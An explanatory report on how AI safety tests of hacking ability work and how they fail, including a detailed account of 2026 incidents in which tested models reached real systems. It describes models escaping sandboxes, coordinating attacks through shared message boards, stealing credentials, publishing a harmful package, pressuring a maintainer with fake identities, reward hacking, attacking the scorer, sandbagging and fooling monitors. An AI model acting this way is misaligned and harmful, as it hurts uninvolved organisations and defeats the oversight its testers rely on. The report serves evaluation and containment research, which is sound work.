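# Safety tests of AI models that may defeat the test, and who can certify that containment held

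## What must be true before a safety test tells us anything?

A dangerous-capability evaluation is a structured test of whether an AI model can do something that would cause severe harm, such as breaking into a company's network or guiding someone through making a biological weapon. AI developers run these evaluations on new models before releasing them, as do outside bodies such as the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and METR, an American nonprofit.

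Safety test results affect whether a developer releases a model at all. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of a dozen developers. Their shared elements include capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model would pose severe risk and need new protections, and a promise to halt deployment if a model reaches such a level before those protections exist. A company wants to know whether a model has crossed a threshold before releasing it, because afterward it may find out through someone's misuse of the model.

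A released model is trained to refuse some requests, and filters around it block others. The filters that stop dangerous hacking activity are called cyber classifiers. Testers often switch these safeguards off. The main reason, given in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025), is that adversaries can get around safeguards in several ways, so a company should estimate what they could do with unrestricted access. Also, if a filtered model fails a hacking task, the tester cannot tell whether the model lacked the skill or the filter blocked it. Developers therefore tend to assess risk in two stages, according to the Frontier Model Forum, their industry association. They assess the model's abilities first and its protections afterwards.

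According to its *Incident Report*, AISI went further in its hacking tests and gave models access to the open internet, because a capable human attacker would have it. These measures are part of elicitation, the effort to bring out the most a model can do. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, warns that testers who do this badly may seriously misjudge a model. Doing it well means that a very capable model with few protections left spends hours trying to hack things. In 2026, models under test at several organisations reached real systems.

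### One run, from prompt to score

Hacking tests often take the form of a capture-the-flag task, an exercise in which the player must retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. AISI's *Tutorial* for Inspect, the institute's software for running evaluations, shows how such a test fits together, and Inspect Evals' *InterCode* page supplies 78 ready-made tasks. (The original collection has 100, but 22 of them need internet access and the compilers left those out.)

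The tester starts from a prompt. In one real example, the objective is to find a flag in the format picoCTF{…}, and the player can read a file that contains the flag in hidden form. The software copies the task's files into a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep a program from affecting anything outside it. Here the sandbox is a container, a walled-off part of an ordinary computer that behaves like a separate small machine.

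The model then works as an agent, which means that the software connects it to tools and lets it take many steps on its own. The model writes a command, the sandbox carries it out and returns the output, and the model chooses the next command. The tutorial's example provides two tools, a command line and the Python programming language, and allows three submissions and thirty messages. A run is one attempt by one agent at one task.

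When the agent submits an answer, a scorer checks whether the run succeeded. In this example the scorer is a line of code that looks for the right flag, but other tests use a second model to grade the work. The score is the share of runs that succeed. Each run also leaves a transcript, which records the agent's actions and usually its written reasoning. Testers can have another model scan the transcripts for refusals, faults in the set-up, or evaluation awareness, which is when a model recognizes or suspects that it is being tested.

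The evaluation environment consists of the computers, network, tools, tasks and scoring software. Containment means that a model under test reaches and affects only what the evaluator has allowed. It fails if the model goes beyond that scope, whether the model broke a barrier or found one open. A sandbox is one means of containment, but containment can fail without a sandbox escape. This happened in July 2026, when some of AISI's agents, which had permission to use the internet, acted against real people and organisations without breaking out of the sandbox.

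### The argument from a low score

If the score is below the danger threshold, the developer concludes that the model is safe to release, at least as far as hacking goes. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) calls this an inability argument, meaning that the system is safe because it crosses none of a set of capability thresholds. According to the paper, developers are likely to rely on this argument early but later be unable to use it, because improving models will eventually cross the thresholds.

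Repeated failures are evidence that a model can't do a task only if each run was a real attempt. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) gives the example of 99% confidence that a model succeeds less than 0.1% of the time on each task. If the true success rate is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n, and with p = 0.001 that chance first drops below 1% at n = 4,603. A tester would have to watch the model fail 4,603 times in a row on every task in the set. Even then, if the model was holding back or one of its tools was broken, the failures would not show that it lacks the ability, and another thousand runs would not change that.

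So the step from score to release rests on premises that no number of runs can supply:

- The model tried, meaning that it did the task as well as it can.
- It used the intended route, so that passing or failing reflects the skill in question.
- The records are intact, so that the score and the transcript match what happened.
- It stayed inside the boundary that the evaluator had set.

A model may perform below its best because it refuses the task, or because the tester gave it poor tools or too small a budget. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites an AISI test on a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks. Raising the budget there from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the largest budget. As OpenAI points out,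 a score from such a test is a lower bound. This is a problem for an inability argument, which needs an upper bound. A model may also be sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test.

The scorer in the run above checks only the flag, not how the agent got it. An agent can get a flag by breaking the protection, as the designers intended, by recalling a published solution, or by finding the answer in a file that somebody forgot to remove. Passing by a route the designers did not intend is called reward hacking. In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) examined 1,435 attempts by six models at 240 tasks and found a demonstrated exploit behind only 62 to 87% of the recovered flags, depending on the collection of tasks. Not all of the rest involved cheating. Of 127 flags that first appeared in a model's reasoning, human reviewers judged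 that the model had worked out 115 and recalled nine.

This premise matters even for the inability argument, which starts from a low score, because testers correct for shortcuts and the correction takes judgement. Without that correction, shortcuts would raise the score, so the test should err on the side of caution. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4, it estimated from the raw results that the model could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. After reviewers struck out the successes that came from reward hacking, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. It is not obvious that a struck-out run should count as a failure, since the model might also have completed the task without the shortcut.

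Testers learn almost everything they know about an agent's effort and route from the records. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which uses hacking as its example, therefore calls for independent review of the transcripts. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) adds that if testers look only at outcomes, an agent can score highly through undetected harmful or dangerous behaviour. But reviewers can find only what the records contain. The agent works inside the environment that produces those records, and any transcript or score it could have altered is poor evidence about it.

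If an agent gets outside the test boundary, its score can mislead in two ways. The agent may bring back an answer, which makes the score wrong. Even if it brings back nothing and the score is correct, the score can omit a demonstrated ability, as when a model fails most of its assigned tasks but breaks into someone else's well-defended server while attempting them.

Even if all four premises hold, the danger line also has to be in the right place, and the tasks have to resemble real attacks. In *AI Sandboxes*, Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026) propose grading each such support as absent, weak, moderate or strong, and ranking the conclusion no higher than the lowest grade among the supports it needs. In symbols, L(D) = min e(d), where L(D) is the highest grade the conclusion D can receive and e(d) is the grade of each necessary support d. If the transcript is the weakest support, running ten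 times as many tasks will not raise that limit. Singh and colleagues warn that even strong grades for every support do not prove the conclusion, since the rule only sets a cap.

### Wrong measurements and failed containment

If a premise is false, the test can cause harm in either of two ways. People may act on a wrong measurement, or containment may fail and people who had nothing to do with the test may get hurt. Singh and colleagues draw much the same distinction between corrupted evidence, which creates false assurance, and a containment breach.

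In a safety test, measurement and containment can fail independently. Suppose a company gives its model forty hacking tasks and will withhold the model if it solves at least twenty. It solves eight. In one case, the test machines were fully isolated and nothing left them, but a faulty setting cut every run short after a few minutes. With a full hour the model would have solved twenty-five, so the company releases a dangerous model. In another case, the timing was right and eight is an accurate result, but somebody had left a network connection open. During one of the failed tasks, the model found a clinic's appointment book that had no password and deleted a week of entries.

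Containment and scoring can both fail at once when an agent leaves the enclosure to tamper with its own score. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) records a dispute over the aim of a 2026 breach by OpenAI's models. OpenAI first reported that the models reached the answers, while an independent investigation found that the attack was aimed at the scorer.

The remedies can conflict. Cutting off a model's internet access protects outsiders, but the model may then perform worse than it would for a real attacker, and so look harmless.

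### What a certifier could vouch for

Singh and colleagues use "certification" only for formal attestation by a third party, which means an outside body states on the record that something meets a given requirement. That is the useful sense here. If a developer states that its own test was sound and contained, with no outside check, that is self-certification. Even third-party certificates can attest to quite different things.

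A certifier might attest that the test environment was well built. It can do this before any model runs, using network diagrams, firewall rules, access records and trials of the emergency stop. The attestation holds only for a given model, because a more capable model needs a more secure sandbox, as AISI notes in describing its sandboxing tools. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that every certificate should state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety configuration, and should become invalid when these change materially.

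Showing that containment held during a test means showing that nothing crossed the containment boundary between the first run and the last. This requires logs from that test and reasons to trust them, even if the enclosure was well built. A test without a breach doesn't show that the enclosure was well built, because a weak one will hold if the model never tries to get out. After its own incident, AISI concluded that containment "should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries".

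A certifier might instead attest that the conclusion drawn from the test is sound. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) illustrates this work. Google DeepMind had argued from evaluations that a model lacked the abilities it would need for scheming, the covert pursuit of aims its developer does not share. The reviewers challenged that argument on grounds unrelated to containment. They objected that DeepMind had offered no proof that the model was not sandbagging, that one set of tests was narrow, and that others were less independent of one another than their number suggested.

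### What makes an outsider independent

A third-party evaluator is any organisation other than the developer that tests models or reviews the developer's tests. An embedded evaluator has staff who work inside the developer, with access close to an employee's. How much either adds to the developer's own claims depends on its funding, its access, its freedom to publish and its power to stop a test.

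Brundage and colleagues hold that individual auditors should have no direct financial stake in the company and that their payment should not depend on the result. They add that this is not enough, because an auditor who hopes for another contract or continued access still has a reason to please the company. In other fields, the usual benchmark for too much dependence on one client is 10 or 15% of a firm's yearly fees. AI auditors may need a higher benchmark because there are so few leading developers.

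To check a claim about a sealed test, an evaluator needs access to the configuration, transcripts and logs, and the freedom to choose its own methods instead of repeating the developer's. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) observes that AI firms are reluctant to grant access to their models, but suggests that more data or computing power may make some important audits possible anyway.

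According to Brundage and colleagues, developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that draw on non-public information. One way is through a redaction right, a contractual power to remove non-public information from an evaluator's published report. Some such power is reasonable, since a report could reveal security details. But readers cannot tell whether a redaction hides a trade secret or an unwelcome finding.

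The power to stop a test matters most for containment. AISI ended every run within an hour of its alarm in July 2026, which it could do because the runs were on its own systems. An evaluator watching a test on the developer's computers may only be able to ask the developer to stop it. Independence also does not guarantee competence. AISI has no model to sell, but it had no monitoring designed to watch those runs in real time.

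## What happened when models under test reached real systems in 2026?

Between July 21 and August 4, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed that models under test had acted against real companies or people. All three cases began in hacking tests where the agents were searching for a flag and the testers had switched off the cyber classifiers. The agents got out in different ways, and the testers took from three days to about seven months to find out.

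### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks and measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI ran it on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which it also sells to the public with safeguards, and a research model it never meant to release. OpenAI had trained the research model, among other things, to be persistent and to work with other agents. The research model took most of the actions described below.

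According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, each run was meant to have its own container, and agents in different runs were not supposed to communicate. OpenAI (2026) stated in an update to its first disclosure that the ExploitGym environment also had no direct internet connection. But agents often need to install software packages, so OpenAI gave them access to Artifactory, a commercial package service that it ran on its own computers. Artifactory downloaded packages from the internet and passed them on. The agents could therefore reach a machine with internet access, and containment depended on that machine only delivering packages. Many runs also used the same Artifactory login.

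Signs of trouble appeared two months earlier, while OpenAI was training models. On May 8 an agent received a spreadsheet task that OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible, because it depended on online files the agent could not open. The agent tried to reach the internet through Artifactory and failed, but it left a file there. On May 12 another agent, which needed a different file, left a note asking other agents to upload it. Agents that found such notes added their own, and Artifactory became a message board. They did not have to bypass any controls to do this, because their shared login already let them write there. By May 26 some agents had reached the internet through a flaw in Artifactory, helped by information from the board. At about the same time, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the board and noticed forbidden internet access.

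On June 26, agents taking the ExploitGym test gained administrator control of Artifactory. The next day, a security tool flagged scanning of OpenAI's research network. Staff traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. The agents continued for another week, until the volume of their activity took Artifactory down late on July 4.

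Another alert followed on July 5. This time the responders found an administrator-level break-in, including an unauthorised user account, and took Artifactory offline the same day. Over July 5 and 6 they removed the shared login from new runs, blocked the known weaknesses and limited what agents could ask the service to do. They also reported the flaw behind the break-in to JFrog, which makes Artifactory. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on July 7.

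OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary of the findings, concedes that the leaders handling the July 5 incident did not know about the message board or understand its significance. OpenAI staff had already come across the board at least twice, in late May and on June 27. The responders in July saw a compromised server and repaired it. The repair incidentally wiped the board, and the agents that had built it went back to work.

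The fix lasted about a day. On July 8 agents were on the public internet again, and on July 9 one of them got past OpenAI's network controls through a further, previously unknown flaw in Artifactory. The agents had also set up a new message board using a different feature of the service. The research model had been in training while the first board was active. OpenAI found that this training had reinforced some elaborate forms of cheating, which may have made the model more likely to try similar things in the test. On July 10 an agent found 14 Hugging Face logins exposed online, checked that they worked, and posted them for the other agents to use.

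OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them used the main message board between July 8 and July 13. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The true totals are probably a little higher, because agents also used smaller boards and METR did not have every message.

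The board began with one agent that was stuck on an impossible task and asked for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had joined, many of which also had impossible tasks. ExploitGym's designers had not realised that in some tasks, the flaw the agent is supposed to use is not usable. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 account for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents organised joint projects to get a passing score anyway, and METR concludes that the attack on Hugging Face grew out of one of these, mainly as an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. By the afternoon of July 11, nearly all the agents then active on the board were taking part.

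One agent wrote in its reasoning that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, and paused. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated the message as authorisation and continued. Others read the board, described the activity as unethical and left. A few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

The break-in lasted from July 11 to July 13. Agents first obtained confidential files from Hugging Face's servers, then ran their own commands there. In under 13 hours they went from a foothold in a single program to administrator-level control across several clusters (groups of machines that work as one). They ran code on 41 of the worker programs that process datasets for the platform. They collected keys to Hugging Face's cloud accounts, private network and messaging system, downloaded four private code repositories, and copied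 some private data into public areas of the site. One agent proposed a change to Hugging Face's own code, but the change never went into the product.

The agents also used exposed credentials to enter four customer accounts on four other services, using one as a relay and another for storage. They took over an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing company, and used it to launch further attacks, but they did not breach Modal's own platform. From July 13 the agents turned back to OpenAI's internal network, and by July 19 they had full administrator access to one of its research clusters. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products.

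Hugging Face was the first to detect the intrusion. It contained it and disclosed it on July 16 without knowing whose model was responsible. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), the agents had carried out tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend, and Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's data had been affected.

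On July 19, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual use of Artifactory credentials. Staff traced this to an ExploitGym run and began stopping the tests, but they had no reason yet to connect it to Hugging Face. On July 20, they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. When they asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials, they learned that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its own investigation. OpenAI told the public on July 21.

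OpenAI took eleven days to notice that its agents were back on the internet, and nine days from the start of the break-in to connect the agents to it. Counting from late May, when a team saw forbidden internet access, it took nearly eight weeks. The July 19 alert was partly luck, because the agents set it off by attacking OpenAI's own systems. If they had left those systems alone, OpenAI might have learned of its part in the break-in from Hugging Face.

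Shutting everything down took even longer. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running on July 20, and by July 23 staff reported shutting down all work with the research model and related models. On July 29, they shut down another version they had since found running.

OpenAI has software that reads models' written reasoning and flags dangerous behaviour, but was not running it on these tests. The company estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI made the estimate knowing what the agents had done. The alert would also have helped only if someone had acted on it. On June 27 a tool did raise an alarm, and staff correctly traced it to a test and let the test continue.

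### Anthropic and Irregular

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests. On July 30, Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which describes three incidents in which Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. All three incidents took place in tests built by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities for their developers.

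Each test set a capture-the-flag task on a simulated network and was supposed to run offline. Anthropic told the model in its prompt that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines it was working with were connected to the internet. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding with Irregular, and neither company noticed. The models could therefore get out without breaking any barrier, and the prompt didn't limit where they could look for the flag.

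The three incidents involved six runs and three models, which responded differently to signs that their targets were real.

Claude Opus 4.7 accounted for four of the runs. The fictional company it was supposed to attack had the same name as a real website. After making little progress with the simulated target, the model found the real company online and broke in. It extracted credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs it eventually recognized that the system was real, but it never stopped because of that. Anthropic's longer assessment, published on September 9, examines the most aggressive run in the most detail. In that run, the model downloaded every user's email address and deleted a user's account. It had assumed that the real company was part of the exercise, and it almost never questioned whether it had permission.

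In the run with Claude Mythos 5, the model published a harmful software package on PyPI, the public registry that most Python programmers use. Fifteen outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security firms that check new packages for harmful code. One firm's scanner leaked its credentials, which the model used to get into that firm's live database. Early in the run, the model had written that publishing the package on the real internet would be an attack and "NOT okay". It then concluded that the internet it could reach was simulated, and it treated later signs that it was real as part of the simulation.

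In the last run, an internal research model lost its target partway through because the test environment automatically shut the target machine down after 24 hours. The model searched for it, scanned about 9,000 addresses and broke into one company's systems. It had tested whether the internet it could see was real and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. Later it found the name of a real company, declared that company out of scope and stopped the attack.

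In July, Anthropic was somewhat encouraged that only the newest of the three models stopped, but warned that three incidents are not a controlled comparison. But in the September assessment, when researchers replayed the research model's run from the point where it had stopped, it backed off within ten steps in only 5.5% of the replays, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

Only PyPI noticed anything at the time, when its automatic security systems removed the package within an hour. Anthropic began its review on July 23 and stopped all its hacking tests the same day. It had identified the three incidents by July 24, and on July 27 it notified Irregular and the affected organisations. The two organisations it managed to reach had not detected the intrusions. The earliest incident dates from April, about three months before Anthropic found it.

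The review also missed a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic found it in August, in a batch of transcripts that its first search had overlooked, while collecting transcripts for an outside investigation by METR. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* names Irregular as the partner here too. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its own target unreachable, so the task was impossible. The model tried to give up, but the command for ending the task failed because of an error in Anthropic's set-up. It tried to give up seven more times during the run.

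In between, it kept looking for the flag. It got onto the internet and found someone else's machine, which it took to be part of the exercise. It gained administrator access, changed settings and read one person's personal information. The run ended only when the model used up its token budget. This brings the total to seven runs and four models. The longest gap between an incident and its discovery is now about seven months. Anthropic searched much more widely and found no other case as serious.

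The length of the runs may help explain the delay. Each one lasted between about 10 and 34 hours of active work, and the trouble often started late. In the Opus 4.7 run that Anthropic examined most closely, the model had taken more than 1,800 actions against the intended target before it turned to the real company. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* adds that monitoring tools flag most of the permitted attacks in a hacking test, so a forbidden one is hard to pick out. Irregular says forbidden attacks occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps.

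That is rare per run, but developers run these tests many times. Irregular typically runs at least thousands of simulations before a model's release, often within two or three days. If the rate were exactly 1 in 10,000, a tester would see one such incident per 10,000 simulations on average.

On July 29, Irregular notified another customer, OpenAI, that OpenAI's models had done something similar. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on August 4 that its models had also been told they were offline, and that one broke into a real website whose domain matched the fictional target's name. The model then found credentials and used them to operate the site. Irregular had checked the fictional name when designing the test, but the check missed the real domain, which was obscure. Irregular writes that several customers were involved but does not name them.

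The two companies' accounts differ on how many test scenarios were involved. Irregular traces the problem to a single scenario and regards the later disclosures as the same underlying issue. Anthropic reports that its three July incidents and the fourth each happened in a different scenario. If Anthropic is right, correcting the company name in one scenario would not have been enough, because the open connection was a problem in several.

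Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. The prompt set no explicit boundaries, nobody had a procedure for confirming that the sandbox was sealed, and no monitor could intervene during a run. An open connection was therefore enough to let the models attack real companies, whereas with several layers it would have been a fault for someone to fix.

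### The UK AI Security Institute

AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools. It was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one, and it ran seven models on the two ranges, for a total of 122 runs. The agents worked inside virtual machines that separated them from AISI's other systems. According to OpenAI, whose model took two of the actions that AISI later catalogued, AISI intended the agents to attack only the simulated networks. The prompt listed the networks that were in scope and some systems that were not, but it did not specify how the agents could and could not use the open internet.

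AISI relied on the agents to follow an unwritten rule against attacking real people. It says it had not previously been clear that models with safety training needed an explicit instruction. It had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

Mistakes in the prompt also contributed by leading the agent, in a number of runs, to believe it could not solve the task without going out of bounds. AISI does not think these mistakes fully explain what happened, because in some runs the agent had the instructions it needed and went out of bounds anyway.

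AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 and GPT-5.6 Sol for two. In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get harmful code into an open-source project on GitHub, a website where programmers share and review code. It created several fake identities and used them to press a volunteer maintainer to approve the change. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless, but the maintainer refused the code.

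The agent also sent messages and files to real people, trying to get them or their AI coding tools to run harmful programs. One person suspected this and opened the code only in an isolated environment. GPT-5.6 Sol did less in its one run. It registered accounts with outside services and briefly put attack code meant for the simulated range on a publicly reachable server. OpenAI reports no evidence that any real system contacted that server.

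All the serious attempts failed, and AISI has found no resulting harm. But a more hurried maintainer might have approved the code, and AISI acknowledges that several attempts came close to succeeding and were stopped by alert people rather than a technical barrier.

The first alarm came on the morning of July 28, when AISI's general security monitoring detected data leaving one of its systems through an anonymity network, which disguises where internet traffic comes from. Within minutes the evaluation team was reading through the agent's activity, and it soon found the GitHub proposal. The team had ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alarm, much faster than the response in either of the other cases. But the agents' unsanctioned activity had begun on July 25. AISI was also fortunate that the agent used an anonymity network, because ordinary web traffic might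 not have stood out in a test with open internet access.

OpenAI learned of its model's part in this on August 3, six days after the alarm, and AISI published its report the next day. AISI also worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and to notify the users they had contacted.

Models took unsanctioned actions in 10 of AISI's 122 runs, or about 8%. Nine of those 10 were among Mythos 5's 43 runs, a rate of about 21%. GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions, both in the same run, out of 35 runs. The five other models took none in their 44 runs combined.

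These percentages are weak evidence of how often a model would do this from a fresh start, because the runs affected one another. One agent left accounts, files and public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. GPT-5.6 Sol also used an access token that another developer's agent had left in public. AISI traces most of the 19 actions to one sustained line of activity by a single agent. The percentages also can't be compared directly with Irregular's 1 in 10,000, because the tasks were different and AISI's agents had permission to go online.

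### Broken, open or granted

OpenAI's agents had to get past working controls, Anthropic's models used a connection that somebody had left open, and AISI's models used one that AISI had given them on purpose. Summaries of these events tend to leave out these differences. A bulletin from CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the European Union's institutions, lists the OpenAI and Anthropic cases as AI agents "escaping their sandboxes", which describes only the OpenAI case.

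The distinction affects what a tester could have done beforehand. Anthropic or Irregular could have found the open connection with a simple check before the first run. OpenAI could not have checked for a flaw that nobody knew about, but it could have assumed one existed and put a second barrier behind Artifactory. A check would have found no fault in AISI's connection, which was working as intended, so the institute would have had to restrict or watch what the agents did with it.

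A single case can include more than one kind of failure, so the table sorts the cases by how the agents reached the outside world in the main incident. For example, OpenAI's agents broke through a barrier to reach the internet, but they built their first message board with a login that OpenAI had given them. On May 13, an agent in a training run that had internet access used someone's exposed Hugging Face login to look for a file.

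| | Barrier broken | Barrier open by mistake | Access granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic and Irregular; also OpenAI and Irregular | AISI |
| Intended boundary | No internet, except packages through a shared service | No internet | Internet for tools; attacks only on the simulated networks |
| What failed | Unknown flaw in the package service | Connection left on; nobody checked | Unwritten rule about using the internet |
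| How the tester found out | Alert about its own network | Anthropic searched old transcripts; Irregular notified OpenAI | General security monitoring |
| Time until the tester noticed | 11 days | Anthropic: about 3 months; fourth incident, about 7 | 3 days |

These incidents could be seen as errors in setting up the tests or as failures in how the models behave. The middle column appears to show a plain configuration error, and in July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment, though it later revised that view. Closing the connection would have prevented all of them, but it would not have addressed how the models behaved when they found it open. In AISI's test, where the connection was open by design, a model went much further than anyone had expected.

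## What does a score mean if the model may cheat, hold back or recognise the test?

A capability score can be too high because of reward hacking, where the model passes tasks without using the skill they are supposed to measure, or too low because of sandbagging, where the model deliberately underperforms. Evaluation awareness matters most in tests of how a model tends to behave, because a model that suspects a test may act better than it otherwise would. For a release decision, the dangerous errors are a capability score that is too low and a behaviour score that is too good, since both make the model look safer than it is.

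### Passes without the skill

The agents that attacked Hugging Face already had a cheat that would have worked. METR found that within hours of starting their message board, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so they could produce the correct flag for any task without breaking into anything. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and believed the scorer would also check their transcripts to see whether they had used the intended flaw. They called an agent "poisoned" once it had seen its flag this way, and some warned newcomers not to look. From the evening of July 9 until the attack began on July 11, most of the activity on the board was aimed at getting around the check they expected.

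METR believes OpenAI had not implemented the check, so an agent that just handed in the flag would have passed. If agents had done this on every task that OpenAI's models had never solved, the score could have risen by as much as 22 percentage points with no change in skill. The agents' mistaken belief about the scorer protected the score, but testers can't rely on such mistakes.

Even when testers catch the cheating, they have to decide how to count it. METR (2026) ran into this when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests its work had to pass. METR was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the model completes half the time. It got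 three very different answers:

- METR's usual rule counts a run with cheating as a failure, which gave 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours.
- Counting those runs as successes gave more than 270 hours, far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks.
- Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the most informative long tasks then had no data at all.

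METR considers none of these a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities relevant to AI research and development were also becoming harder to measure.

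More than one model has cheated on this scale. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) is a survey of such cases from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at tasks in an early version of MirrorCode, a programming test. Cursor, which makes a code editor, had another model review 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on a test of software repair. The reviewing model judged that 63% of the successes came from looking up a known solution. These are striking cases and don't show how often models cheat on average. The studies that Rogero cites disagree on whether more capable models cheat more often.

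Asking a model not to cheat has helped little. In a 2025 METR experiment that Rogero reproduces, a model cheated in 80% of runs with the original prompt and in 70% when the prompt asked it not to reward hack. When the prompt asked it to use only methods the designers likely intended, it cheated in 95%. Differences of this size may be partly chance, but none of the wordings came close to stopping the cheating.

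The newest models may cheat less, and if so, their raw scores need less correction. In December 2026, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covered a report that found OpenAI's and Anthropic's latest models far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. But METR had warned in its GPT-5.6 Sol report that a sharp fall in visible misbehaviour could make it more worried, because the models might have learned to avoid detection.

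### Failures without inability

Sandbagging is harder to study than cheating, because a deliberate failure can look the same as an honest one. Training records provide some evidence. Anthropic searched the training of Claude Mythos 5 for episodes in which the model recognised a constraint and then argued its way around it. Late in training, an automated classifier flagged about 2% of episodes. In 18.6% of the flagged episodes from this model's training, the model had made up an excuse to give up. In one example it called a task infeasible, reconsidered, and then declared it impossible anyway.

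Together these figures suggest a rate of roughly 4 episodes in 1,000. That would barely change most scores, and a model that gives up to save effort is not trying to mislead anyone about its abilities. But the rate comes from ordinary training tasks. In a test for dangerous abilities, a model that understood the stakes might have a reason to fail on purpose, and the training rate can't be used to estimate how often it would.

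Testers mostly read the model's reasoning to rule out deliberate failure. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be strategically underperforming. OpenAI's answers to a checklist about the model also raised METR's confidence. For a later model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR similarly relied on the test results, the model's reasoning, and OpenAI's claims about its training and elicitation. The evidence against deliberate underperformance has therefore depended partly on the developer's own claims.

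Reading the reasoning works only if the model writes down what it is doing. In one benchmark that Rogero cites, 72% of reward-hacking episodes contained an explicit rationale. If sandbagging were similar, a reviewer who relied on stated intentions would miss more than a quarter of cases. The reasoning can also mislead the reviewer. Anthropic ran one of its automated monitors on the transcript in which Mythos 5 published a harmful software package. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions when the reasoning was included, and about 50% when it was removed. The model had kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor accepted this claim.

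A model can also fail a task for good reasons. Anthropic now trains models on some tasks that a legitimate obstacle makes impossible, and rewards the model only for accepting failure. It also replayed the run in which its internal research model lost its target, with an added instruction that the model could end the task without penalty if the environment was broken. In every replay, the model ended the task within four turns. A tester worried about containment would want this behaviour, but ordinary scoring would count it as a failure, even though the model might have solved the task if its target had stayed available.

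### Behaviour under suspicion

A model that shows evaluation awareness in a behaviour test may be acting well only because it knows it is being tested. OpenAI uses a broader term, metagaming, for any reasoning about oversight or feedback that lies outside the task's scenario. A model can do this without settling whether it is in a test. It may go back and forth, or use words like "evaluation" and "training" interchangeably. It is therefore risky to treat the share of runs in which a model voices suspicion as the share in which suspicion affected its behaviour.

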